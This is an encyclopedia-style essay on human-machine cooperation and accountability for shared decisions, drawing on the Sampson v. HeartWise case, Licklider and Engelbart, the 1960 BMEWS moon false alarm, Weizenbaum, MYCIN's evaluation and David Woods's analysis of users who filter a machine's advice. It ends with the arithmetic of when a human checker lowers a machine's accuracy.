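# Human-machine cooperation in AI systems and accountability for shared decisions

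## What cooperation and accountability mean when a person decides with a machine

Human-machine cooperation is an approach to computer design in which a person and a system both contribute to the same decision or task, with the system supporting the person's part. Designers have proposed it since about 1960 as an alternative to replacing people outright. The diagnostic programs of the 1980s drew on the idea, as do today's assistants and agents. Its advocates say it will lead to better decisions. They also say it addresses worries about risk and trust, because if a person takes part in a decision, someone can answer for it. A court case from Alabama shows a difficulty with that reasoning.

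### The Sampson case

In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to have his heart checked. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December. The Supreme Court of Alabama described what followed in its 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. The clinic licensed a screening program from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Texas, where HeartWise employees entered them into software that marked each result "normal" or "abnormal" according to fixed protocols. Sampson's report put the ultrasound measurements of his left ventricle in the normal range. A physician at the clinic reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson. His mother testified that the nurse practitioner gave him, in substance, a clean bill of health. Seventeen days later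 he collapsed and died, and a private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

The physician testified that no one had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died, and that he did not believe the images ever went to HeartWise. HeartWise's representative testified that no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic, because clinical judgement was left to the clinic.

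The court sent the negligence allegations against the doctors and the clinic back to the lower court because those defendants had never asked for judgment on them. It rejected the negligence theory against HeartWise, partly because interpreting the results was not HeartWise's job, but revived the allegation that HeartWise's advertising had been fraudulent. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says of the case only that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, and omits the fraud allegation. More than seven years after the death, it was still undecided whether the clinic or its doctors had been negligent.

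Sampson's case is an imperfect example of a wrong diagnosis. HeartWise called its product a screening program, not a diagnostic one, though Sampson's widow disputed this. The cardiologist who testified for her said that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a 29-year-old. The measurements may well have been correct, and the mistake was in what people took "normal" to mean. Misunderstanding a result in this way is probably more common in these arrangements than a program naming the wrong disease.

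### Kinds of system, and kinds of cooperation

HeartWise's software resembles a simple expert system, a program that applies encoded specialist knowledge, usually rules, to give advice or a diagnosis. An intelligent assistant is software that answers requests or carries out tasks for a user, from Apple's Siri to assistants that run on language models. When a decision has to be explained afterwards, an investigator can in principle find the rule behind a rule-based program's answer, but a language model has no such list of rules to check.

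Two further terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, as when a radiologist signs every report before it leaves the department. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person monitors it and can intervene, as when a nurse watches a pump that adjusts its own dose. Both terms describe when the person can act, but not how much that person understands.

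They also do not settle how the person and the system divide the work. In the most familiar arrangement, the system recommends and the person approves. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes this as current practice in radiology, where a program suggests a diagnosis from an image and a radiologist confirms or rejects it. A persistent risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, even when other evidence contradicts the system.

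A critiquing system reverses the order. The doctor enters her own plan, and the program comments on it, for instance by pointing out that two of the drugs interact. She has to form a view before she sees the machine's, so she has her own reasons to give if anyone asks. But she does all the original work, and the program can only help with the plans she thinks of.

In the remaining form, the person and the system divide the task. Some designers who work this way treat person and machine as one unit, called a joint cognitive system, and design and judge their combined performance. The Sampson case was in practice a division of labour, although it looks like approval on paper because a physician reviewed the report. Clinic staff measured, software classified, and the physician planned treatment, but nobody had the job of reading the film.

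Real deployments mix these forms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that looks for bleeding in head scans. The program highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the image and decides what to do. The paper's framework adds a second layer of people around the program and clinician, such as a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a safety officer who monitors the program's performance for drift. If the hospital also lets the program sort the queue of scans, part of the task has moved from approval to division, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should.

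### What accountability is

Many writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. Bovens complained that the word "resembles a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning for it. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify his conduct to the forum. The forum can question him and judge his answers, and its verdict can have consequences for him. The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

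The actor usually begins by telling the forum what he did and why. The forum then questions him, may challenge both the facts and the legitimacy of his conduct, and passes judgment. Bovens sided with scholars who think that without the possibility of sanctions there is only a non-committal exchange of information, though no penalty actually has to be imposed. He chose the milder word "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, still get people redress, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. Consequences can range from fines and disciplinary measures to bad publicity.

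Accountability differs from transparency, because a developer can publish a program's error rates without any particular body examining them. Control is broader than accountability. A hospital that orders its doctors to double-check every scan directs their conduct before anyone has had to justify anything, whereas accountability works mainly after the fact. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also describes it as mainly retrospective, and includes establishing the facts and assigning causality in the process. A forum can therefore start calling people to account before it knows who, if anyone, did wrong.

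Writers on AI have adopted the scheme with few changes. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) names developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as possible actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors as possible forums. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that use language models, makes the standards of judgement a separate element and holds that an accountability relation exists only when actor, forum, standards, process and implications are all present. A company that issues a long safety report to nobody in particular does not meet this test because it has no forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that Bovens's followers similarly consider transparency and explainability necessary but insufficient for accountability.

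A program does not fit the role of actor because, although it can print reasons, a forum cannot make it face consequences. The forum therefore has to look for the people behind the program, and it runs into what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding the organisation to account as a body, or its head, or any member for the whole, or each person for his own contribution. Disciplinary tribunals take the last approach with medical errors and try to establish how far the physician's own performance met professional standards. This suits a doctor who worked alone, but when software did part of the work, the tribunal examines only part of what went wrong.

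Accountability in this sense is easy to confuse with three neighbouring ideas, and the Sampson case separates them fairly well.

| Idea | What it settles | In the Sampson case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal responsibility | Whose acts contributed to the harm | Arguably the clinic's choice of test and the reassurance people drew from the report |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame | The widow's cardiologist criticised the clinic and expressly spared HeartWise |
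| Legal liability | Whom the law obliges to pay or bear a penalty | Open for the clinic and its doctors; HeartWise cleared of negligence but not of fraud |
| Accountability | Who must explain himself, to whom, with what at stake | The physician and HeartWise's representative both had to explain under oath |

Accountability and liability are different, although usage varies and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, for example, includes liability under accountability. A doctor who explains her actions to a tribunal and is cleared has been accountable without being liable. An insurer can also meet a liability by quietly settling a claim, and the family may never learn what happened.

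### Fair blame, and two ways to miss it

A tradition in moral philosophy going back to Aristotle holds that it is fair to blame someone only if they knew what was going wrong, or could have found out, and had enough control to do something about it. Gaube and colleagues reach nearly the same two conditions from an engineering perspective. They write that an overseer can intervene only with the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out, and they warn that poor designs make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

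In the Sampson case, the conditions look easier to satisfy for the clinic than for the company. The clinic's own employee made the ultrasound film, so the clinic could have found out that nobody had read it, and the clinic chose whom to screen. The knowledge condition fails in an example from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, reported by Bettelheim. A plausible recommendation rests on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to verify the inputs. The AMA also argues that physicians have no control over much of how developers build these tools and hospitals deploy them, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece about US federal agencies, raises the related concern that a reviewer can satisfy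 a human-in-the-loop requirement and still lack the information, time or institutional backing to challenge the system.

When these conditions fail, an accountability gap can open, and it can take two forms. In one, nobody answers for the decision. The developer points to a licence that leaves decisions to doctors, the doctor points to a score whose basis she cannot inspect, and the hospital points to a protocol that everyone followed. Andreas Matthias's term "responsibility gap" fits this form. He applied it to machines that learn, whose makers cannot predict what they will do.

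Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. Cooperative designs are particularly prone to this because liability tends to fall on the person involved. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a systematic review, found no agreed answer on who is liable for AI errors. Some of the work it covers assigns liability by the form of cooperation, holding that the creators of an autonomous product should answer for harm it causes in proper use, while clinicians remain liable where they can evaluate an assistive tool's output independently. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* finds a comparable division in Romanian law, under which a hospital that lets a system decide without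 a doctor can be directly liable. Adding a doctor to approve each output therefore adds a check, but it may also change who is liable. Whether that is fair depends on whether the doctor can really evaluate the output.

The AMA, which has a stake in the outcome, proposes moving liability to vendors and to health systems that require their doctors to use a tool. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports the AMA's broader principle that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. That principle seems right but incomplete. If a legislature shields doctors and no vendor or hospital takes on the duty, it will have replaced one accountability gap with another.

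### Better outcomes, better answers

Whether cooperation improves outcomes is therefore a separate question from whether it leaves someone properly answerable for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emergency department sees 100 patients with a bleed in the brain. Doctors alone would spot 88 of the bleeds, a program alone would spot 93, and the two together would spot 91. Cooperation improves on the results of unaided doctors but falls short of complementarity, in which person and system together do better than either alone.

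In one of the nine cases where the doctor and the program missed a bleed, the program gave the scan a low score, and the doctor, who had a minute to read it, agreed. When the family asks why the bleed was missed, she cannot explain the score, and the developer replies that the final decision was hers. The department treats patients better than it did before but is worse at answering for its mistakes. If its doctors went back to reading every scan unaided and writing down their reasons, every family could get an explanation, but the department would miss three more bleeds per hundred.

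A hospital can also decide who is accountable without establishing whether care improves. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes such a rule at a hospital in Shenzhen. The developers, who include the hospital's own AI center, are liable for proven design flaws, insufficient training data and known errors they failed to correct. The hospital is responsible for training, audit logs and proper deployment. Clinicians keep ultimate responsibility for the final decision, and a clinician who overrides a correct recommendation is liable for the resulting harm. If the program and the clinician are both wrong, a shared review divides the liability case by case. This allocation of duties is unusually clear, but it also seems to give a doctor in doubt a reason to agree with the program, because she may share liability if they are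 both wrong but bears it alone if she wrongly overrides it.

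## The 1960s and 1970s: partnership proposed instead of automation

In the 1950s, engineers dividing a job between people and machines usually tried to give each part to whichever did it better. The best-known guide came from a 1951 report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. Fitts and his colleagues thought people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, computing and doing many things at once.

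The list goes out of date as machines improve, because they take over more functions and leave the person with whatever remains, whether or not it makes a sensible job. Nehemiah Jordan, another American psychologist, objected in 1963 that the comparison favored machines from the start, because an engineer who can describe a human function precisely enough to compare it with a machine's can generally build a machine to do it. Fitts's group had already advised great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down, which is what a human on the loop has to do.

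### Licklider's symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider also began from what people and computers do well, but asked how they could think through a problem together. He could find no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he wanted to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had measured noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating comparable figures, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would involve.

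This is a sample of one, as Licklider admitted, and he was both subject and experimenter, but it makes his proposal concrete. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would do the work between decisions, such as retrieving data, plotting graphs, running simulations and testing hypotheses against the data. It could also make simple evaluations of suggested actions where there was enough basis for statistical analysis, and would play a secondary role in diagnosis. People would handle very improbable situations, which he thought designers could not ignore because many small probabilities can add up to a large one.

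Licklider expected the division between person and computer to blur. He imagined both recalling relevant precedents, and the computer then suggesting a course of action that matched the person's intuition. In such cases, he wrote, it would be difficult to separate the two contributions in analysis. He was describing successful cooperation, but an investigator trying to establish why a decision went wrong would have the same difficulty.

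Licklider contrasted symbiosis with two other arrangements. In a "mechanically extended man", a term he took from J. D. North, the person directs everything and the machine merely extends his arm or eye. In "humanly extended machines", the designers tried to automate the whole task but had to leave people the functions that proved infeasible to automate. Those people "are there more to help than to be helped". Licklider called such systems "semi-automatic" and did not say which he had in mind, but the US Air Force's air-defence network was named the Semiautomatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes how SAGE's computers processed radar data and helped operators to track, identify and potentially intercept hostile aircraft. Operators did not always accept this help. Donald MacKenzie's history *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), quoted in the blog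 post *SAGE* (2011), describes installations in the late 1960s where staff laid makeshift plastic overlays on their screens and worked more or less as their predecessors had in the Second World War.

Either kind of system can have a human in the loop. For example, a radar operator might confirm the computer's classifications because no programmer could get the last few per cent right. She formally has a decision to make, but the designers have not built the system to help her make it.

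Almost none of the equipment Licklider needed existed. He listed five prerequisites:

- **Time-sharing.** A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person to think, so many users would have to share it. He pictured "thinking centers", networked libraries with computing power, within 10 or 15 years.
- **Memory hardware.** Storing a technical literature would take billions of bits and, at current prices, billions of dollars.
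- **Memory organisation.** A user had to be able to find an item by name or by pattern, without a search through everything in order.
- **Language.** People give one another goals, whereas programmers had to give computers each step.
- **Input and output.** He wanted a desk surface on which person and machine could both draw and write, shared wall displays for teams, and perhaps speech.

He argued for talking to computers by speech because nobody could take a general or a company president away from work to learn typing. He thought the president would want a computer only as a hobby, since business moves slowly enough for meetings, but the general might have ten minutes to make a critical decision.

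Nothing on the list concerns recording who decided what. Licklider argued for the partnership throughout on grounds of effectiveness, saying it would perform intellectual operations much better than a person alone. He also expected it to end. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to become capable of much militarily significant problem-solving in about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, although he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". If effectiveness is the only reason to keep a person involved, that reason disappears once the machine does better alone, a problem that advocates who revived his idea after 2005 would have to face.

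### Engelbart's augmentation

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a longer-term programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). By augmentation he meant increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He thought this capability belonged to a whole system, made up of a person and the language, artefacts and methodology that person is trained to use. A better tool therefore achieves little if the user's methods and training stay the same. To show how much tools shape thought, he had people write with a pencil tied to a brick. He suggested that if pencils had always been that heavy, people would have written less and organised their ideas differently.

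Engelbart's main example is an architect designing a building at a screen. She enters the slope of the site and tries out an excavation. The computer, which he calls a "clerk", does the calculations, redraws the view and keeps the working notes in a linked structure that she and her colleagues can revisit. She makes the design decisions. Engelbart wanted to keep the notes so that people could build on earlier reasoning, but they would also let a colleague find out why she had moved a wall. This record comes closer to supporting accountability than anything in Licklider's paper, though Engelbart did not propose it for that purpose.

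In San Francisco in December 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated a working system with a mouse, linked documents and two people editing a shared screen from different places. The demonstration showed that the equipment could work, but it did not measure whether people who used it made better decisions. Engelbart treated the person and the tools as a single unit, an idea that later reappeared in research on joint cognitive systems.

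### The moon over Norway

On 5 October 1960, seven months after Licklider's paper came out, the US Air Force's Ballistic Missile Early Warning System reported an attack to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs. This was the kind of improbable situation that Licklider had said people should handle. The Air Force was still bringing the system into service. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, projected two fans of radar, one above the other, and computers used the echoes to estimate a missile's path and area of impact.

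The official record is short. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force history, says that the rising moon set off an alarm at level five, the highest at the time, days after the site began initial operation. No predictions of impact followed, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues for the Defense Department, gives the same account and adds that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also treated the alarm as false.

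MacKenzie's version, quoted in *SAGE*, is more dramatic. Thomas J. Watson Jr., IBM's president, was visiting the war room with two other business leaders when the alarm number began to climb. Senior officers ran in, and someone hustled the visitors into an office. Level five meant 99.9 per cent certainty of an attack. But the ellipses that should have marked the targets on the map never formed, and the display of minutes to impact stayed blank. The post adds that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack very unlikely.

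The official histories confirm the date, the cause and the missing impact predictions, but do not mention Khrushchev or the 99.9 per cent. That figure cannot have been a measured success rate, because the site had been running for less than a week and had never faced an attack. According to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), some sources describe a calm check and others something close to panic. In *human error & the infallible computer* (2024), a mailing-list exchange between Rae, Lana and McCarty, Lana credits the Canadian deputy commander, Air Marshal C. Roy Slemon, with averting a nuclear war by breaking the rules. Neither official history mentions a broken rule, so that version is best left aside.

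The software's designers had written it to track fast-rising missiles and had not considered that the radar might pick up the moon, almost a quarter of a million miles away. The program counted repeated sightings of one object as sightings of many. In 1957 the Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. It had also planned tracking radars that would reduce false alarms, but a lack of money delayed them, and Thule's was not finished until July 1961. It is unclear whether that radar would have caught this error.

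A single case can show that people are able to catch an error a system's designers never imagined, but not how often they will. The officers also had unusually good grounds for doubt, since the system's own displays contradicted its alarm. Later false alarms suggest that such contrary evidence matters at least as much as having a person present. In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow reached NORAD's live displays. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, quoted in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling the president when his assistant reported that other warning systems showed no launches. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* lists four false alarms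 besides those of the Cuban missile crisis, and in three of them the decision not to respond came after satellite sensors showed no attack.

After another run of false alarms in 1980, caused by a failed 46-cent chip, Defense Secretary Harold Brown advised President Carter to keep trusting the "human element" of the warning system. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic, because the same officers might have reacted differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or relations had been worse. He also complained that officials blamed chips, or whoever had loaded the wrong tape, and avoided harder questions about how the organisation had designed its command system. Ray, writing about 1960, similarly calls the moon "the first offender" and describes the engineering fix, but he names no person or company that should have thought of it. The officers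 prevented a disaster, and as far as these histories record, nobody had to explain why the moon had been overlooked.

### Decisions that should stay with people

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it, and some psychiatrists began to talk of automated treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. He thought that a judge or a therapist draws on the experience of living a human life among other people, which no computer could share. He reported that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum found the idea of computer judges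 abhorrent. In a review the same year, McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent.

Weizenbaum's rule is clear about a computer that passes sentence but much less clear about one that advises a judge. His second argument applies to both. He wrote that programs introduced to help people make decisions had grown until no one understood them, and by then their users could not do without them. Nobody could say what criteria such a system used to reach its results, so nobody could properly defend a decision that relied on it. He gave the example of the secret bombing of Cambodia, when the Pentagon used its computers to turn genuine strike reports into false ones. When this came out, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lamented that officers had become slaves to their computers, talking as if the machines were responsible for a falsification that people had ordered.

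A typed page, supposedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979, reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The page may be genuine, but its poor provenance makes it weak evidence of what IBM taught its managers. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, relays Jonty Wareing's account that someone found the page among their father's work papers, that a flood later destroyed it, and that IBM's archivists could not locate a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Willison believes the image first appeared online in February 2017, and *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) gives the date as the 17th. That post also describes its writer hearing the principle as a computer science student, so the idea may well be older than the image.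 By contrast, mr_peter_morris (2025), in *Motto Origin*, traces another IBM slogan, "Machines should work. People should think", to printed advertising of about 1967.

Unlike Licklider's argument, this one still applies as machines improve. But its conclusion does not strictly follow, because although a computer cannot answer for a decision, the manager who delegated the decision to it can.

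## The 1980s: expert systems recast as advisers

Licklider had expected the computer to play a secondary role in diagnosis. By the late 1970s some expert systems could choose a diagnosis and a treatment themselves once someone had typed in the facts, and their designers had to decide what the doctor would do. They usually modelled the program on a hospital consultant, so it would advise and the doctor would remain in charge of the patient. The best documented example is MYCIN, which doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections.

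### A consultation with MYCIN

MYCIN's knowledge consisted of about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the developers' 1984 book about the project. A typical rule listed some conditions and gave the conclusion they supported, with a number for the strength of the evidence. The program worked backwards from its goal. To choose a drug, it had to identify which organisms might be causing the infection, so it looked for rules with conclusions about organisms and then tried to establish their conditions using other rules. When no rule could settle a condition, it prompted the user for the answer.

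*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a 34-year-old man at Stanford, whose doctors did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment. The program issued 43 numbered prompts. The first few were for his name, age, sex and race, and the next were for laboratory cultures and current drugs. The user then reported neurological symptoms, which led the program to consider meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Later prompts covered tuberculosis, rashes, the composition of the spinal fluid, past surgery and whether he lived in a crowded environment.

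At prompt 35 of a consultation with MYCIN, the user had to enter whether the patient had caught his infection in hospital. The user typed WHY instead, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. The program had already established that the man had bacterial meningitis, that no organisms were visible in the stained sample, that he had not had neurosurgery and that he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, the rule would count this as evidence for *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.75, and for several other bacteria. The user then typed HOW to find out why the program treated the infection as bacterial, and MYCIN listed the numbers of seven rules. When the user typed HOW again to check the man's age, MYCIN replied that the user had entered it as 34.

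MYCIN recommended ampicillin and gentamicin to cover four kinds of bacteria. It calculated the doses from the patient's weight and warned against mixing the two drugs in one bottle. When the user ruled out ampicillin to see what would happen, the program offered penicillin with gentamicin and compared the two plans.

These facilities would have helped anyone who had to account for a bad prescription. Rules carried the name of the doctor who wrote them, and some also had a justification and a reference. One rule about fungal meningitis, for example, depended partly on the patient's race. A user could print the rule, read the claim about susceptibility given to justify it, look up the 1976 article it cited, and dispute all of it.

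But MYCIN could explain its advice only by citing its rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that the system did not distinguish causal connections from statistical correlations or rules of thumb, and that its rules often left out the mechanism that made them true. A doctor could therefore tell a tribunal which rule had led to the advice and still be unable to say why anyone should believe it.

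### The 1979 evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested whether specialists would accept the program's prescriptions. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The selection had to include tuberculous, fungal, bacterial and viral cases, with at most three viral. The researchers summarized each case up to the point of treatment and gave the summaries to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The human participants could consult any book and had no time limit. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

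Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer. Each specialist first wrote his own prescription, then marked the others as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better, out of 80 | Cases, out of 10, in which at least five evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
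| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is better evidence that the program prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists than that it outperformed them. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small number, and the physician had deliberately chosen hard ones. The low scores all round show how much experts disagreed. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked the program's choice unacceptable.

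The treating physicians had also covered every treatable organism, but by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN prescribed fewer drugs, which matters because antibiotics have side effects and can allow further infections to develop.

The study covered only MYCIN's prescriptions by themselves. MYCIN's designers intended a doctor to read the program's advice and then decide what to do, but the study did not include that step.

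### Why good advice was not enough

Stanford's doctors never used MYCIN routinely, and its developers never tried it on the wards. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, explains why. Two of the medical experts were leaving, money was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in the design's theoretical shortcomings. The program worked, so the developers could still have run a clinical trial, but they decided against it because they expected doctors to reject the program on practical grounds.

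A doctor who wanted advice from MYCIN would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour when the machine was busy. The program also controlled the conversation, so a doctor who knew the crucial fact at the outset had to wait until prompted for it. The developers chose this design so that the program would have to interpret only short answers to specific questions, rather than a doctor's free description of the patient in English.

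Most doctors also seemed satisfied with the antibiotics they chose and saw no need for help, although the team had evidence that physicians often chose badly. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the team's original expectation, that a demonstrated need and a high-performing program would be enough, "naive". It mentions legal liability only briefly, as a reason doctors would want explanations, since a physician who prescribes without understanding the alternatives may be negligent. The developers' account gives much more attention to typing and wasted time than to fear of lawsuits.

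Their next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors follow experimental plans for cancer chemotherapy. This time the team began by studying how information moved around the clinic. Doctors already filled in a paper form at each visit, so ONCOCIN displayed the same form on a screen. They could complete it in almost any order, and the program worked out its recommendation while they typed. They could accept or change the recommended treatment, then sign a printed note for the patient's chart. The session took five to seven minutes and replaced work they would have done anyway. Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of the program in May 1981.

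ONCOCIN's success with its users suggests that many of MYCIN's problems came from inconvenience that better equipment could fix. Some people instead blamed the consultant model itself.

### The user as filter

David Woods, a human factors researcher at the American engineering company Westinghouse, examined the model from the user's point of view in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He described a hypothetical expert system in which the user starts a session, the machine asks for data and offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. He left readers to judge how many real systems fitted this description, but he cited the MYCIN evaluation as an example of measuring success by whether the machine alone was usually right.

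The user of an advisory expert system was formally a human in the loop with the last word, but Woods pointed out that in practice the user had two jobs. One was to serve as the machine's interface to the world, gathering data about the patient or equipment that it could not observe directly. The other was to filter out the machine's bad answers. Designers provided features to help with the first job but not the second. When users did not take to such systems, designers tended to treat acceptance as a problem with the users. Woods quoted one proposal to let physicians enter the facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of them.

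The filtering role produces what Woods called a responsibility/authority double-bind. The person is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its answer, with little help in deciding which. Woods expected people to respond in one of two ways. Some would always reject the machine's advice, finding or inventing reasons to think it unreliable. Others would stop overriding it altogether, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them, and so would give up the responsibility they nominally held. The Shenzhen hospital's liability rule would push doctors towards never overriding the machine.

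Woods contrasted this with referral to a human specialist. A family doctor who sends a patient to a surgeon usually hands over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the decision. If she consults a program instead, she remains responsible, but it is unclear how much of the authority she keeps.

Woods had little evidence of the bind in expert systems, which were still new, so he relied on reports of it with simpler decision aids and on a study of operators at an automated steel mill. He also acknowledged that little was known about how well people could tell a machine's good answers from its bad ones. The numbers that accompanied those answers were not much help. MYCIN expressed the strength of evidence as certainty factors. It combined two factors a and b in favour of the same conclusion as a + b(1 − a), so two rules worth 0.5 each gave 0.75. Woods warned that confidence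 values of this general kind usually support only a ranking, though systems displayed them as if the differences between them were meaningful. A diagnosis at 0.8 ranked above one at 0.4, but that did not mean it was twice as likely. The figure also did not account for what would happen if the doctor left the less likely disease untreated.

Explanations could help, and MYCIN offered them, but Woods had heard commercial developers worry about providing them. A competitor might learn from a series of rule traces how to build a similar product. Some developers of diagnostic systems also feared that technicians who learned from good explanations would leave and compete with their employer.

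### When checking makes things worse

Woods concluded that a poorly matched person and machine might do no better than the machine alone, and possibly worse. That may seem odd, since the person is there to catch mistakes, but it follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the machine is right in a proportion p of cases. The person catches a share d of its errors and puts them right, but also wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers, and each wrong override produces an error. The accuracy of the two together is then

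p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

The first term covers correct answers that the person leaves alone, and the second covers errors that she corrects. Suppose a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so that p = 0.9. A person who corrects 60 per cent of its errors gains 60 right answers, but if she also overrides 10 per cent of its correct answers, she loses 90. The pair then get 870 right, or 0.87, which is worse than the machine alone. If she overrides only 5 per cent of the correct answers, she loses 45 and the pair reach 0.915.

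Her overrides leave overall accuracy unchanged when she spoils as many cases as she rescues, or pf = (1 − p)d. The highest rate of wrong overrides she can make without lowering accuracy is therefore f = d(1 − p)/p. The table shows how this rate falls as the machine improves, for a person who always catches 60 per cent of its errors.

| Machine accuracy, p | Machine errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the person catches | Break-even rate of wrong overrides, f |
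| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 200 | 120 | 0.150 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 60 | 0.067 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 30 | 0.032 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 12 | 0.012 |

At p = 0.98, the person can wrongly override at most 12 of the machine's 980 correct answers without lowering the pair's accuracy. The checker who improved the weaker machine, with her 5 per cent rate of wrong overrides, would change 49 correct answers to wrong ones and reduce the pair's accuracy to 0.943.

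The same condition can be written as d/f > p/(1 − p). The left side measures how much more readily the person rejects a wrong answer than a right one. The right side is the odds that the machine is correct, which are 9 to 1 at p = 0.9 and 49 to 1 at p = 0.98. Telling people to be more sceptical does not solve the problem, because it usually raises both d and f. They need information that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

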